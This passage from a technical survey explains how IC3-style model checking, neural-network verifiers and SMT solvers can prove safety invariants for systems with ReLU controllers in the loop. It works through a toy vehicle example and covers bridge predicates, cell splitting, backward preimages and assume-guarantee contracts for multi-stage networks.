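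The vehicle shows how a proof can fail even though a simple invariant exists. A vehicle at rest anywhere between 9 and 10 stays where it is, so at p = 10, v = 0, both p + v and p' + v' are exactly 10. α,β-CROWN proves strict inequalities, but here neither p + v > 10 nor p' + v' < 10 holds, so further splitting cannot help. An exact SMT solver avoids this problem because it searches for a step from p + v ≤ 10 to p' + v' > 10 and finds none. With a tolerance, the verifier could prove p' + v' < 10.001, but this shows only that each step leads into a slightly larger set. If IC3 used this check to build frames, each frame would be slightly looser than the one before, and no two would ever be equal.

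### The price of generalisation

Generalisation takes the most time in IC3 even on circuits, where a query takes a small fraction of a second. When the system contains a neural network, each attempt to drop a literal requires a query that includes the whole network, and deciding such a query exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, as Marzari and colleagues note. A cube around a state has four bounds for the vehicle and twelve for an aircraft model with six state variables. Li and colleagues set a limit of 30 seconds in their first code example. If each of the twelve attempts to drop a bound reached that limit, a single lemma would take six minutes, and a proof may need thousands of lemmas.

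On circuits, IC3 avoids many of these queries by using the solver's report of which literals its proof used. SMT solvers can report this too, and a network verifier could in principle do so with little extra computation. The verifier proves that no successor lies in s by showing, for each part of the box, that a particular bound of s fails. IC3 can drop any bound that was not needed in any part without another query, provided the larger cube still contains no initial state.

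Running the network on a few hundred sample states would also rule out many larger cubes before the verifier starts. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a GPU, so one batch could test several larger cubes. Nobody appears to have measured how much time these shortcuts would save in an IC3 loop.

### Blocking regions instead of points

IC3 could in theory exclude a circuit's states one at a time, but the vehicle has infinitely many states. Excluding the point p = 10, v = 1 still leaves p = 10, v = 0.99 and every other point nearby. IC3 therefore has to work with regions from the start, both when it finds a predecessor and when it adds a lemma.

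*IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2013) explains why IC3's method for circuits does not carry over to systems with real-valued variables. In a circuit, IC3 deletes the next-state variables from the solver's assignment, and the rest is a cube of predecessors. With real numbers, a comparison such as p' = p + v involves both the current and next states and cannot be split into a part for each. A complete description of the predecessors therefore has the form "there exist p' and v' such that…". Rewriting such a formula as an equivalent one without "there exist" is called quantifier elimination, and it can be very slow.

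Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki (2014), in *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs*, avoid most of this work with model-based projection. They start from the solver's solution and compute a region around it that contains only true predecessors. With arbitrary regions, the algorithm might never terminate, but their projection can produce only finitely many regions for a given formula, and together these cover all the predecessors. In the best case, IC3 needs only a few of them. They implemented the method in a tool, Spacer, which clearly outperformed an earlier extension of IC3 on 799 software benchmarks. *Compositional Verification of Procedural Programs using Horn Clauses over Integers and Arrays* (2015) later applied the idea to programs with arrays, for which full elimination can take exponential time but model-based projection takes only polynomial time.

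The same idea works for a ReLU network. Suppose IC3 is computing the states from which the vehicle's next speed is at least 1, and the solver returns p = 4, v = 0. The ReLU is active at this point, so IC3 can fix it as active and solve (9 − (p + v))/2 ≥ 1, which gives p + v ≤ 7. This generalizes the single solution to a half-plane of states that all lead to a speed of at least 1. For a larger network, one would run the network on the solution, record which neurons are active and fix that pattern. There are finitely many patterns, so there are also finitely many regions.

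*Property Directed Reachability for Generalized Petri Nets* (Amat, Dal Zilio and Hujsa, 2022) applies a similar idea to Petri nets, which model concurrent systems by moving tokens between places. When a sequence of moves leads from one state to a bad one, the method computes all the states from which the same sequence is possible and also ends in a bad state. In both cases, the algorithm keeps the route of one example and searches for other states that can follow it. Amat and colleagues do not expect their method to settle every problem, but when it proves a property, it returns an inductive invariant that another program can check.

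*Generalized Property Directed Reachability* (Hoder and Bjørner, 2012) uses interpolation to find lemmas. Once a solver has proved that no step leads from a frame into a bad region, an interpolant is a condition on the next state that holds for every successor of the frame and for no state in the bad region. The solver builds it by combining inequalities from the proof, so it can contain a comparison that nobody supplied. If IC3 blocks p = 10, v = 1 relative to the initial states, possible interpolants include p ≤ 4 and p + v ≤ 6.5. However, this method needs a proof from which an interpolant can be extracted, and α,β-CROWN's answers do not include such a proof. Cimatti and colleagues also point out that generalising by interpolation does not exploit relative induction.

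Their own method needs neither quantifier elimination nor special rules for enlarging lemmas. It works with a finite list of predicates, such as p ≤ 10 or v ≤ 0, and treats two states as equivalent if they agree on all of them. To test a lemma c relative to a frame F, it sends the solver this query, where x ~ y means that x and y are equivalent:

F(x) and c(x) and x ~ y and Next(y, y') and y' ~ x' and ¬c(x')

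The system may jump to an equivalent state, take one real step and jump again. If the query has no solution, no real step can violate the lemma. The formula contains only one copy of Next, and so one copy of the network.

The jumps can also create false alarms. If the list contains only the comparisons from the vehicle's initial condition and safety property, the vehicle can start at p = 4, reach the real state p = 4, v = 2.5, and jump to p = 4, v = 7, which leads past the wall. The algorithm then tests whether the real system can follow the same path. If it can't, interpolation supplies new predicates that rule the path out, and the search continues with all its old lemmas. For a path of k steps, this test needs k copies of the network, so checking false alarms would take a lot of computation. They would be less frequent if the user supplied good predicates at the start. Cimatti and colleagues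 prove that their algorithm always terminates once the list contains enough predicates to prove the property. For the vehicle, adding p + v ≤ 10 is enough. This guarantee does not hold if the solver returns "unknown" for a query.

On a set of linear arithmetic problems, the method solved every problem that the same researchers' earlier version of IC3 had solved, plus 20 more. One run used 800 predicates. A traditional approach that computes the whole abstract system in advance solved only 10. None of these benchmarks involved a neural network, but this version of IC3 needs little beyond yes-or-no answers and example states, so it is probably the easiest version to connect to a network verifier.

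All these methods work best when the system is linear or piecewise linear. Environments with products of variables or trigonometric functions need additional techniques. *Interpolation and Model Checking for Nonlinear Arithmetic* (2021) develops an interpolation procedure for polynomial formulas and a way to expand a single solution into a set of solutions. *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA* (2018) reduces nonlinear problems to linear ones step by step. *Generalized Property-Directed Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2019) extends IC3 to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

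### Half-planes, boxes and the choice of lemmas

A single half-plane, p + v ≤ 10, proves that the vehicle is safe. But network verifiers take boxes as input, so one might prefer an invariant made of boxes. Ten are enough:

k ≤ p ≤ k + 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 9 − k, for k = 0, 1, …, 9

The initial states have v = 0 and p ≤ 4, so they lie in the boxes for k = 0 to 3. No box extends past position 10. Consecution also holds. From any state in box k, the next position q is at most (k + 1) + (9 − k) = 10, so q falls within the position range of some box j. Since q is at least j, the next speed is at most (9 − j)/2, within that box's limit of 9 − j. The ten boxes therefore form an inductive invariant, and a verifier can check them with one call per box. The five staircase conditions found earlier do the same with four boxes of unequal width.

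The number of boxes needed depends on the gap between the reachable states and the unsafe ones. Suppose the wall were at 9 instead of 10. The vehicle would still be safe, and p + v ≤ 9 would still prove it, but no finite number of boxes would. The vehicle approaches 9 at ever smaller positive speeds, so at least one box would have to contain infinitely many of its states. That box would also contain a state with the speed of an early one and the position of a much later one, from which the vehicle would pass 9 on its next move. Boxes become even less practical with more state variables, since a grid with ten divisions per variable has a million boxes in six dimensions.

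If every half-plane is allowed, IC3 has no finite list of literals to choose from. A compromise is to fix a few directions in advance, such as p, v and p + v, and let IC3 choose the thresholds. For the vehicle, the search never ends if IC3 makes each lemma as strong as possible by lowering its threshold until the query fails. Relative to the initial states, the strongest lemma of this kind is p + v ≤ 6.5. It holds after one step but not after two, so the next frame needs p + v ≤ 7.75, the one after that p + v ≤ 8.375, and so on. The thresholds approach 9 without reaching it, and no two frames are ever equal. With the weaker lemma p + v ≤ 10, the proof finishes at once. IC3 should therefore try thresholds that already occur in the property before it looks for tighter ones.

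### Predecessors as preimages

Finding the predecessors of a region means computing its preimage under g. For a ReLU network in a linear environment, the preimage of a polyhedron (a region bounded by flat surfaces) is a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities. On these inputs g is a linear formula, so requiring g(x) to lie in the target polyhedron only adds more linear inequalities.

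The vehicle has one ReLU and therefore two patterns. For the target 8 ≤ p ≤ 9.5 with 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.25, the active case gives 8.5 ≤ p + v ≤ 9 and the inactive case gives 9 ≤ p + v ≤ 9.5. These two pieces join into one strip, but in other networks the pieces can be far apart. For example, a network with two neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its output is at least 1 when x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, so listing every piece soon becomes impractical, even though many patterns never occur.

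The survey by Marzari and colleagues includes one method that computes every piece of the preimage exactly and two tools, INVPROP and PREMAP, that approximate it by bound propagation. All three consider a single pass of the network. For a closed loop, the calculation must also include the environment, because the state affects the next state both directly and through the network's action.

IC3 can use both under-approximations and over-approximations of the true preimage. An under-approximation contains only states that lead to the target, so IC3 has to block all of them. If one is reachable, so is the target. An over-approximation contains every state that leads to the target, so blocking all of it is sufficient. It may also contain reachable states that do not lead to the target, in which case IC3 cannot block the whole set and must divide it.

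### FABRIC: searching from both ends

*Property Directed Abstract Interpretation* (Rinetzky and Shoham) describes IC3 as a backward search from the unsafe states, constrained by forward reasoning. The search may add states to its backward sets, but only if this creates no new path from an initial state to a violation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) also combines forward and backward analysis, but it computes each separately and then compares the results. Its proofs cover a fixed number of steps for systems with a ReLU controller, nonlinear dynamics and a bounded disturbance.

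Because of the disturbance, a state can have several successors. A state may reach a target if at least one successor lies in it, and must reach the target if all of them do. Suppose an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scaled each of the vehicle's moves. From p = 9.5, v = 1, the next position would be between 10 and 10.5, so the vehicle may pass the wall. From p = 9.5, v = 1.2, it would be at least 10.1, so the vehicle must pass it. A safety proof has to include every state that may reach the unsafe set, so it needs an over-approximation. A proof that the system reaches its goal needs states that must reach the goal, so it uses an under-approximation.

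Akinwande and colleagues introduce an algorithm called DRiPy to compute the over-approximation. It encodes the network and the bounds on the motion as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that may reach the target, and these values define a box. The bounds on the motion are loose over a large region, so DRiPy repeats the calculation inside each new box until the box hardly shrinks.

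The tests used a cart called TORA, a simplified car with four state variables and a simplified aircraft with six, each with three sizes of network. After five backward steps, the boxes from HyBReach-MILP, the best earlier method, had more than 40 times the volume of DRiPy's for the car and more than 2,900 times for the aircraft. DRiPy was also faster on both systems.

Under-approximations were harder to find. The best method, CRISP, samples states from the over-approximation and keeps those whose successors are all in the target. It fits a box among them, then checks the whole box with a forward analysis. CRISP took two to three minutes for the car and about an hour and a half for the aircraft. BURNS, the only existing tool for the same task, found larger boxes for the cart but no usable ones for the other two systems.

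FABRIC splits the proof for the car's 50 steps between two directions, computing 47 steps forward from the initial states and 3 backward from the unsafe set. The system is safe for all 50 steps if no forward set intersects the unsafe set and the last forward set intersects no backward set. A similar calculation with under-approximations shows that the system reaches its goal. Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC's running times with those of a purely forward analysis, which proves both properties in one run.

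| System | Forward only | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, large network | 3.29 | 8.92 | 16.70 |
| Car, small network | 1,303 | 292 | 281 |
| Car, large network | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft, large network | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

For the car, FABRIC was faster by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7, depending on the network, even counting the time for both of its runs. For the aircraft, it helped only with safety, and for the cart it was slower throughout. A few backward steps can therefore save a lot of forward computation, but only when the forward steps take a long time to compute.

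FABRIC has no counterpart to IC3's comparison of neighbouring frames, so its proofs hold only up to the last step analysed. IC3 could still use components of FABRIC such as DRiPy, which searches for predecessors within a given region. That region could be the frame F(k−1). If the program then had no solution, the target would have no predecessor in the frame, and IC3 could add its lemma. Otherwise, the resulting box would become the next proof obligation, and IC3 would split it if it could not block the whole box. With refinement, DRiPy took 10 to 20 minutes for five steps of the aircraft model. IC3 may need a new set of predecessors after every failed query, so running it on a system of that size would require much faster preimage calculations or very few lemmas.

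## Splitting the induction check between the network and its environment

Every IC3 query about a closed loop involves a network, which suits a network verifier, and an environment, which suits an SMT solver. Zhou and Tripakis split each induction check so that each tool handles the part suited to it. Their method tests whether a given candidate invariant is inductive and does not search for one, but IC3's queries have nearly the same form as these checks.

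### One condition replaced by two

For a system with a network in the loop, consecution reads:

(Inv and Net and Env) ⇒ Inv'

Net, the formula a = f(s), and Env are the network and environment parts of the transition relation. Zhou and Tripakis introduce a bridge predicate, which is a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, and replace consecution with two conditions:

- Network condition: (Inv and Net) ⇒ Bridge
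- Environment condition: (Bridge and Env) ⇒ Inv'

The environment does not appear in the network condition, and the network does not appear in the environment condition.

The network and environment conditions together imply consecution. If a state s satisfies Inv and a = f(s), then the pair (s, a) satisfies Bridge by the network condition. Any next state s' the environment allows then satisfies Inv by the environment condition.

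The converse is also true. If consecution holds, we can choose "Inv and Net" as the bridge. The network condition then holds trivially because both sides are the same formula, and the environment condition is the original consecution check. A suitable bridge therefore always exists, but this one saves no work because the SMT solver must still process the entire network. It is the most exact bridge possible, since every valid bridge must admit all pairs (s, f(s)) with s in Inv, and this one admits no others. A useful bridge admits some extra pairs so that its description can be much shorter, but none of these pairs may lead out of Inv.

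### Why the bridge must mention the inputs

The shortest bridges mention only the network's outputs. Zhou and Tripakis use a counter to show that such a bridge can fail. The counter's state is a whole number s that starts at 0 and should cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3. A network reads s and outputs a number a. If a is negative, the environment adds 1 to s, and otherwise it resets s to 0. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3. The condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is therefore an inductive invariant.

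Within this invariant the network outputs only −1 and 1, so the most precise bridge over outputs alone is "a = −1 or a = 1". This bridge also admits the pair s = 3, a = −1. The network never produces that pair, but the environment condition covers it, and it leads to s = 4, so the check fails. No other output-only bridge can succeed, because all the others admit the same pairs and more.

A bridge over inputs and outputs solves the problem:

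(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1)

The first part implies that the next state is between 1 and 3, and the second implies that it is 0. The vehicle example also needs a bridge of this kind. The vehicle may choose any speed from 0 to 4.5, and its next position may be anywhere up to 10, but it never chooses a speed of 4.5 when its next position is 10.

### Building the bridge cell by cell

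Zhou and Tripakis build such bridges automatically. They cover the candidate invariant with regions C1 to Cn, which we will call cells. For each cell Ci, a network verifier computes bounds Bi that contain every output of the network on that cell. The bridge is:

(C1 and B1) or (C2 and B2) or … or (Cn and Bn)

The network condition now holds automatically, because any state in the candidate lies in some cell and the verifier guarantees that the network's action lies within that cell's bounds. This remains true even if the bounds are loose or the cells overlap.

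The environment condition separates into n small checks, one per cell:

(Ci and Bi and Env) ⇒ Inv'

None of these formulas contains any weights, so their length doesn't grow with the number of neurons. Zhou and Tripakis add in their slides that a solver can check the formulas in parallel.

The algorithm begins with the whole candidate as a single cell and divides only the cells that cause trouble:

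```
check(Inv):
    queue = [Inv];  bridge = []
    while queue is not empty:
        C = remove a cell from queue
        B = bounds on the network's outputs over C      # network verifier
        if (C and B and Env) implies Inv':              # SMT solver
            add (C and B) to bridge
        else if (C and B and Env) implies not Inv':     # SMT solver
            return NOT INDUCTIVE, C
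        else:
            split C and add the parts to queue
    return INDUCTIVE, bridge
```

The proof for a cell can fail because the bounds admit actions the network never takes there. Splitting the cell can fix this, since smaller cells usually have tighter bounds. The proof can also fail because the candidate is not inductive, and then no amount of splitting will produce a bridge. The algorithm therefore also tests whether every state in the cell, combined with every action within the bounds, leads out of the candidate. If so, every state in the cell is a CTI, because the network's real action is among those tested and Zhou and Tripakis assume that the environment always allows at least one next state.

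This test is stricter than necessary when the environment is uncertain. A state is a CTI if any of its successors leaves the candidate, but the test requires all of them to leave. If states can leave the candidate only when an unknown factor takes its largest value, some successors stay inside however small the cell is. The algorithm can then neither prove nor refute the cell, so it keeps splitting it forever. A simple remedy would be to pick a state from the cell, run the network on it, and use the SMT solver to search for a single successor outside the candidate.

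### The vehicle in five cells

To run the algorithm on the vehicle, we describe its state by p and q = p + v, as we did to turn its invariant into a box. The candidate invariant is that p and q both lie between 0 and 10. In one step the vehicle moves to position q and sets its speed to a = ReLU(9 − q)/2, so the new sum of position and speed is q + a. The old position p has no effect on the step, so we only need to divide the range of q.

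On a cell l ≤ q ≤ u, interval bounds on the pipeline give

ReLU(9 − u)/2 ≤ a ≤ ReLU(9 − l)/2

The SMT solver has only these bounds, so it must allow for the largest q occurring with the largest a. The proof therefore succeeds exactly when u + ReLU(9 − l)/2 ≤ 10. Bisecting each failing cell gives the following run.

| Range of q | Bounds on a | Largest q + a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 4.5 | 14.5 | split |
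| 0 to 5 | 2 to 4.5 | 9.5 | proved |
| 5 to 10 | 0 to 2 | 12 | split |
| 5 to 7.5 | 0.75 to 2 | 9.5 | proved |
| 7.5 to 10 | 0 to 0.75 | 10.75 | split |
| 7.5 to 8.75 | 0.125 to 0.75 | 9.5 | proved |
| 8.75 to 10 | 0 to 0.125 | 10.125 | split |
| 8.75 to 9.375 | 0 to 0.125 | 9.5 | proved |
| 9.375 to 10 | 0 | 10 | proved |

Four bisections produce five cells, which are enough to prove the candidate inductive. The first attempt fails because it pairs q = 10 with the speed that the pipeline sets at q = 0. Each bisection reduces this mismatch. The algorithm does not split the lower half of the range, because the vehicle is still far from the wall there and a rough bound is enough. Cuts at 5.5, 8.25 and 9.625 would have needed only four cells, so cutting at midpoints adds just one cell here.

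In the last row, the largest sum is exactly 10, the boundary case that α,β-CROWN cannot prove alone. The split check succeeds because the ReLU is inactive throughout the cell, so the bound on a is exactly zero and the SMT solver can prove q + 0 ≤ 10.

The same algorithm never finishes on the candidate p + v ≤ 9, although that is also an inductive invariant. The topmost cell always has the form l ≤ q ≤ 9, and its largest sum is 9 + (9 − l)/2, which exceeds 9 however close l is to 9. The speed bound (9 − l)/2 cannot be tightened, because the pipeline outputs exactly that speed at q = l. A bridge exists, such as "q ≤ 9 and a ≤ (9 − q)/2", but the algorithm cannot build it because its bounds on the output do not depend on the input within a cell. Completeness therefore holds for bridges in general but not for the ones this algorithm constructs. Linear relaxations, which bound the output by a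 linear formula in the input, can avoid the splitting in this example.

### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that a network steers through a plane. The network reads the position (x, y) and outputs a and b, and the object moves to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). In a second version, the unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales both increments. The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. It has to reach a target near the top right corner without leaving a safe rectangle.

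The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle, with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. It contains all the starting positions and lies inside the safe region, so only consecution remained to check. For each version of the system, Zhou and Tripakis trained nine ReLU networks with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons. They computed the output bounds with AutoLiRPA, the bound propagation engine inside α,β-CROWN, and used the SMT solver Z3 for the environment. For comparison, they also ran Z3 on the undivided condition with a one-hour limit. The table gives times in seconds.

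| Network | Z3 alone, fixed moves | Z3 alone, uncertain moves | Divided, fixed moves | Divided, uncertain moves | Splits, fixed / uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 51.59 | 39.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 12 / 14 |
| 2×40 | 113.69 | 296.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 13 / 13 |
| 2×48 | 410.14 | 3,002.20 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 10 / 8 |
| 2×56 | 1,203.76 | timeout | 0.42 | 0.46 | 8 / 9 |
| 2×64 | timeout | timeout | 0.76 | 0.61 | 15 / 12 |
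| 2×128 | timeout | timeout | 2.21 (refuted) | 1.43 | 64 / 28 |
| 2×256 | timeout | timeout | 1.68 | 1.18 | 27 / 23 |
| 2×512 | timeout | timeout | 3.04 | 2.30 | 60 / 45 |
| 2×1024 | timeout | timeout | 1.94 | 5.23 | 38 / 102 |

Z3's running time rises steeply with the size of the network, while the divided check never takes more than about five seconds. The divided check's time seems to depend more on the number of splits than on the number of neurons. With fixed moves, the largest network needed fewer splits than the 2×512 network and took less time. Zhou and Tripakis trained only one network per size for each version, so the results can't show how much the number of splits varies between networks of the same size.

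Each split halves a cell along both dimensions, dividing it into four. For the largest network with fixed moves, 38 splits produced a bridge of 115 cells, and with uncertain moves, 102 splits produced one of 307. These bridges are tiny compared with the networks, which have about a million weights between their two layers.

The 2×128 network with fixed moves was the only one for which the candidate was not inductive. After examining 160 cells, the algorithm found one whose states all leave the rectangle in a single step. The system may still be safe, because the cell may be unreachable and the safe region extends slightly beyond the candidate on every side.

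Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, for 50 steps on the nine systems with fixed moves. At each step, these tools over-approximate the set of positions the object can reach. JuliaReach doesn't support discrete steps, so they gave it a continuous-time version of the maze. Both tools finished every run within seconds. NNV could not prove safety for the 2×40 and 2×512 networks, and JuliaReach could not for 2×512 and 2×1024, because their over-approximations extended beyond the safe region. The divided check proved all three systems safe for unlimited time.

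Zhou and Tripakis also claim in the appendix that the new tool verified safety in every scenario, but this overlooks the refuted candidate. For the 2×128 network, both reachability tools proved safety for 50 steps, and no tool proved anything about later steps. The comparison is also uneven because the reachability tools needed no candidate invariant, though Zhou and Tripakis do not present it as systematic.

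### Limits of the method

The maze has only two state variables, and each move adds just a tenth of the network's output to the position. An error of 0.5 in an output bound therefore shifts the predicted position by only 0.05, so large cells can pass the induction check. The vehicle needs tighter bounds because its speed is added to its next sum without being scaled down, and an environment that amplified the network's output would need even tighter ones.

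The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With d variables, halving a cell along every dimension produces 2ᵈ parts, or 64 for the six variables of the simplified aircraft. Splitting only near the edge of the candidate, where small errors matter most, saves less in higher dimensions because a larger share of the cells touch the edge. If we divide each side into eight, 28 of the 64 cells touch the edge in two dimensions, compared with 215,488 of 262,144 in six.

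Zhou and Tripakis also use only candidate invariants made of boxes, so a condition such as p + v ≤ 10 needs a change of coordinates first. If the change is linear, the weights of the network's first layer can include it.

Zhou and Tripakis note that the algorithm may split cells forever, although this never happened in their tests. A result in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) helps explain when it must stop. If a state moves to a point strictly inside the target set, and the computed bounds shrink to a point as the box around the state shrinks, then every sufficiently small box around that state passes the check. Bisection therefore finishes if every state of a closed, bounded candidate moves strictly inside it. The candidate p + v ≤ 9 does not meet this condition, because q = 9 leads to 9 again. The condition isn't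 necessary, though, because p + v ≤ 10 also fails it at q = 10 but still has a proof in five cells.

The order in which the algorithm processes queued cells can matter when the candidate is not inductive. For the vehicle, the candidate p + v ≤ 8 is too strong, and the cell 7.5 ≤ q ≤ 7.75 refutes it because the new sum there is at least 8.125. But a state with q = 7 moves to a sum of exactly 8, so the algorithm can never settle a cell whose upper end is 7. If it always processed the cell ending at 7 next, it would split forever and never reach the cell that refutes the candidate. Processing cells in the order they were created avoids this.

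### From failed cells to lemmas

Zhou and Tripakis's method stops when it finds a refuting cell, and they leave the discovery of invariants to future work. No published method appears to pass such cells to IC3, but they have the form IC3 needs, because each is already a region in which every state is a counterexample to induction.

In the vehicle example, suppose the candidate is only the safety property p ≤ 10, and q ranges from 0 to 20. The algorithm proves the lower half of this range, because a vehicle with q ≤ 10 stays in front of the wall for one more step. It splits the upper half and finds that the vehicle passes the wall from every state with 15 ≤ q ≤ 20. IC3 can block this cell in F1, since it contains no initial state and the sum is at most 6.5 after the first step.

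If IC3 drops the upper bound, it gets the lemma q < 15. Later refuting cells give q < 12.5, q < 11.25 and so on, but the bound never reaches 10. Here too, IC3 does better if it tries the threshold from the safety property first. It then blocks all states with q > 10 at once, and the lemma p + v ≤ 10 completes the proof.

IC3 must still check whether a refuting cell is reachable. The cell that refuted p + v ≤ 8 contains the reachable state p = 6.5, v = 1.25, so IC3 would trace the cell's predecessors back to an initial state and could not exclude the cell.

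A simpler approach is to delete every box that fails. Ye and colleagues do this for systems in which a neural network forms part of the dynamics and the control input can be chosen freely. Their algorithm starts with the entire allowed state space and, for each box, looks for one input that keeps all states of the box inside the current set. It bisects boxes for which it finds none and discards those that still fail at a minimum width. Because each deletion shrinks the set that the remaining boxes must stay in, the algorithm repeats the test until nothing changes. It always terminates because the minimum width allows only finitely many possible sets. If the final set isn't empty, some choice of inputs can keep the system in it forever.

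In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of deletion when a ReLU network describes the whole dynamics, and they search for the inputs with mixed-integer programming.

With a fixed controller there is no input to choose, so each test only has to bound the next state. If the method were applied to the vehicle with 0 ≤ p ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 20 as the starting set and a minimum width of 1 for q, the first round would delete everything above q = 10. The second would split the rest into the same five cells as before and delete nothing. The method would then have derived p + v ≤ 10 from p ≤ 10 without an initial guess.

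With a minimum width of 2, however, it would discard the cell from 8.75 to 10 because the cell's bounds are too loose. It would then have to discard every other cell too, because every vehicle with a sum below 9 eventually passes 8.75. Deletion removes cells without checking whether they are reachable, so one cell that is too coarse can make the whole proof fail. IC3 would remove such a cell only after showing that it contains no reachable state.

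The cells could also speed up IC3's many queries. The output bounds on a cell depend only on the network, not on the lemma IC3 is testing. IC3 could therefore store the bounds and reuse them in later queries, running the verifier only when a cell needs further splitting. For the vehicle, the bounds for the five cells that prove p + v ≤ 10 also prove p + v ≤ 9.5, with no new query about the network.

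## Dividing a chain of networks into stages with contracts

A bridge predicate separates the networks from the environment, but it treats the whole pipeline as one network. This is inconvenient when one stage takes camera images and the next takes two numbers, or when engineers retrain only one stage. Engineers can place a similar predicate at every interface in the chain, so that each check contains a single stage.

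### A counter for the stages

We make each stage its own transition and add a variable c to the state to record which component runs next. The state must also store the outputs d and a until a later component uses them. Each of the vehicle's old steps now takes three transitions. Variables not listed in a row keep their values.

| c | Component that runs | Effect | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stage 1 | d' = ReLU(9 − (p + v)) | 1 |
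| 1 | Stage 2 | a' = d/2 | 2 |
| 2 | Environment | p' = p + v and v' = a | 0 |

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) uses such a counter in its model of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The variable pc is 0 while a run-time check accepts or rejects the image, 1 and 2 while a network estimates position and heading, 3 while the controller picks a command, and 4 while the aircraft moves. Then pc returns to 0.

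The invariant consists of one condition for each value of c. With q = p + v as before, and with all quantities non-negative, the vehicle's conditions are:

- c = 0: q ≤ 10
- c = 1: q ≤ 10 and d ≤ ReLU(9 − q)
- c = 2: q ≤ 10 and a ≤ ReLU(9 − q)/2

Consecution splits in the same way. Stage 1 must lead from the first condition to the second, stage 2 from the second to the third, and the environment from the third back to the first. In this example, the first two checks are immediate, and the last is the two-case argument that originally proved p + v ≤ 10. A chain of n stages needs n such checks plus one for the environment. When n = 1, the condition between the network and the environment is a bridge predicate. The third condition mentions q, although stage 2 never reads it, for the same reason that a bridge must mention the network's inputs. As with bridges, suitable conditions exist whenever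 the whole loop has an inductive invariant, though the most exact ones may be as large as the networks.

The counter also helps IC3 because each single-transition query then contains only one stage. Suppose IC3 tries to block the states with c = 0 and q > 10. Their predecessors have c = 2 and q + a > 10, and the predecessors of those have c = 1 and q + d/2 > 10. Stage 1 never produces such a d from a state with q ≤ 10. With exact preimages, IC3 could therefore learn the lemma "if c = 1, then q + d/2 ≤ 10", a condition on the estimator's output that nobody supplied. The search is longer, however, because IC3 has to work backward from the wall through every stage to reach the vehicle's previous position.

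### The assume-guarantee rule

We stated the three conditions above for the whole system. A contract covers one stage, and someone who knows only that stage can check it. It consists of an assumption about the stage's input and a guarantee about its output. The guarantee may also refer to the input.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes the simplest rule for combining such checks. If one component satisfies a property P under an assumption A, and the rest of the system satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P.

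For a chain in a loop, let x0 be the current state and let xi be the output of stage i. Stage i has the assumption Ai and the guarantee Gi. A candidate Inv is preserved if four conditions hold:

1. Every stage meets its contract: if its input satisfies Ai, its input and output together satisfy Gi.
2. Inv implies A1.
3. Inv and the guarantees G1 to Gi together imply A(i+1), for every stage before the last.
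4. Inv, all the guarantees and Env together imply Inv'.

The proof goes through the stages in order, starting from a state x0 in Inv. By the second condition, x0 satisfies A1, so G1 holds for stage 1. By the third condition, x1 satisfies A2, so G2 holds for stage 2, and the same argument applies to each later stage. Since all the guarantees hold, the next state is in Inv by the fourth condition.

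Only the first condition involves networks, one at a time. The other three compare short formulas, which suits an SMT solver. For the vehicle, stage 1 may assume 0 ≤ q ≤ 10 and must guarantee 0 ≤ d ≤ ReLU(9 − q). Stage 2 may assume d ≥ 0 and must guarantee 0 ≤ a ≤ d/2.

The estimator's contract assumes that the environment keeps q at 10 or below, and the environment can do so only if the estimator and stage 2 satisfy their contracts. This circular argument is sound because the environment's guarantee applies to the next step, so each guarantee depends on earlier ones and the first depends on the initial states.

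Circular reasoning fails without a delay. Suppose one component sets x to the current value of y, and another sets y to the current value of x. Each satisfies the contract "if the input is non-negative, so is the output". But x = y = −1 is consistent with both components, so the contracts don't guarantee that either value is non-negative. If one component instead outputs its value a step later, and its initial output is non-negative, then induction over time shows that both values are always non-negative.

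*A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (Ishii, 2024) gives an example in which two components' contracts depend on each other. A counter adds its input to a running total, and a delay component returns the total as the counter's next input. The counter guarantees a non-negative total if its inputs are non-negative, and the delay guarantees non-negative inputs if the totals are non-negative. The rule for combining the two contracts requires that dependencies within one round form no cycle. A neural pipeline breaks this requirement if a later stage feeds an earlier one within the same time step. The designer must then add a delay or treat the stages in the cycle as one component.

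### An estimator that makes errors

So far the vehicle's estimator computes the distance to 9 exactly, which no trained network would. Suppose it may overestimate by up to e. Its contract becomes:

0 ≤ d ≤ ReLU(9 − q + e)

Stage 2 still halves d, so the new sum of position and speed is at most q + ReLU(9 − q + e)/2. We assume that e is between 0 and 1 and that q ≤ 10.

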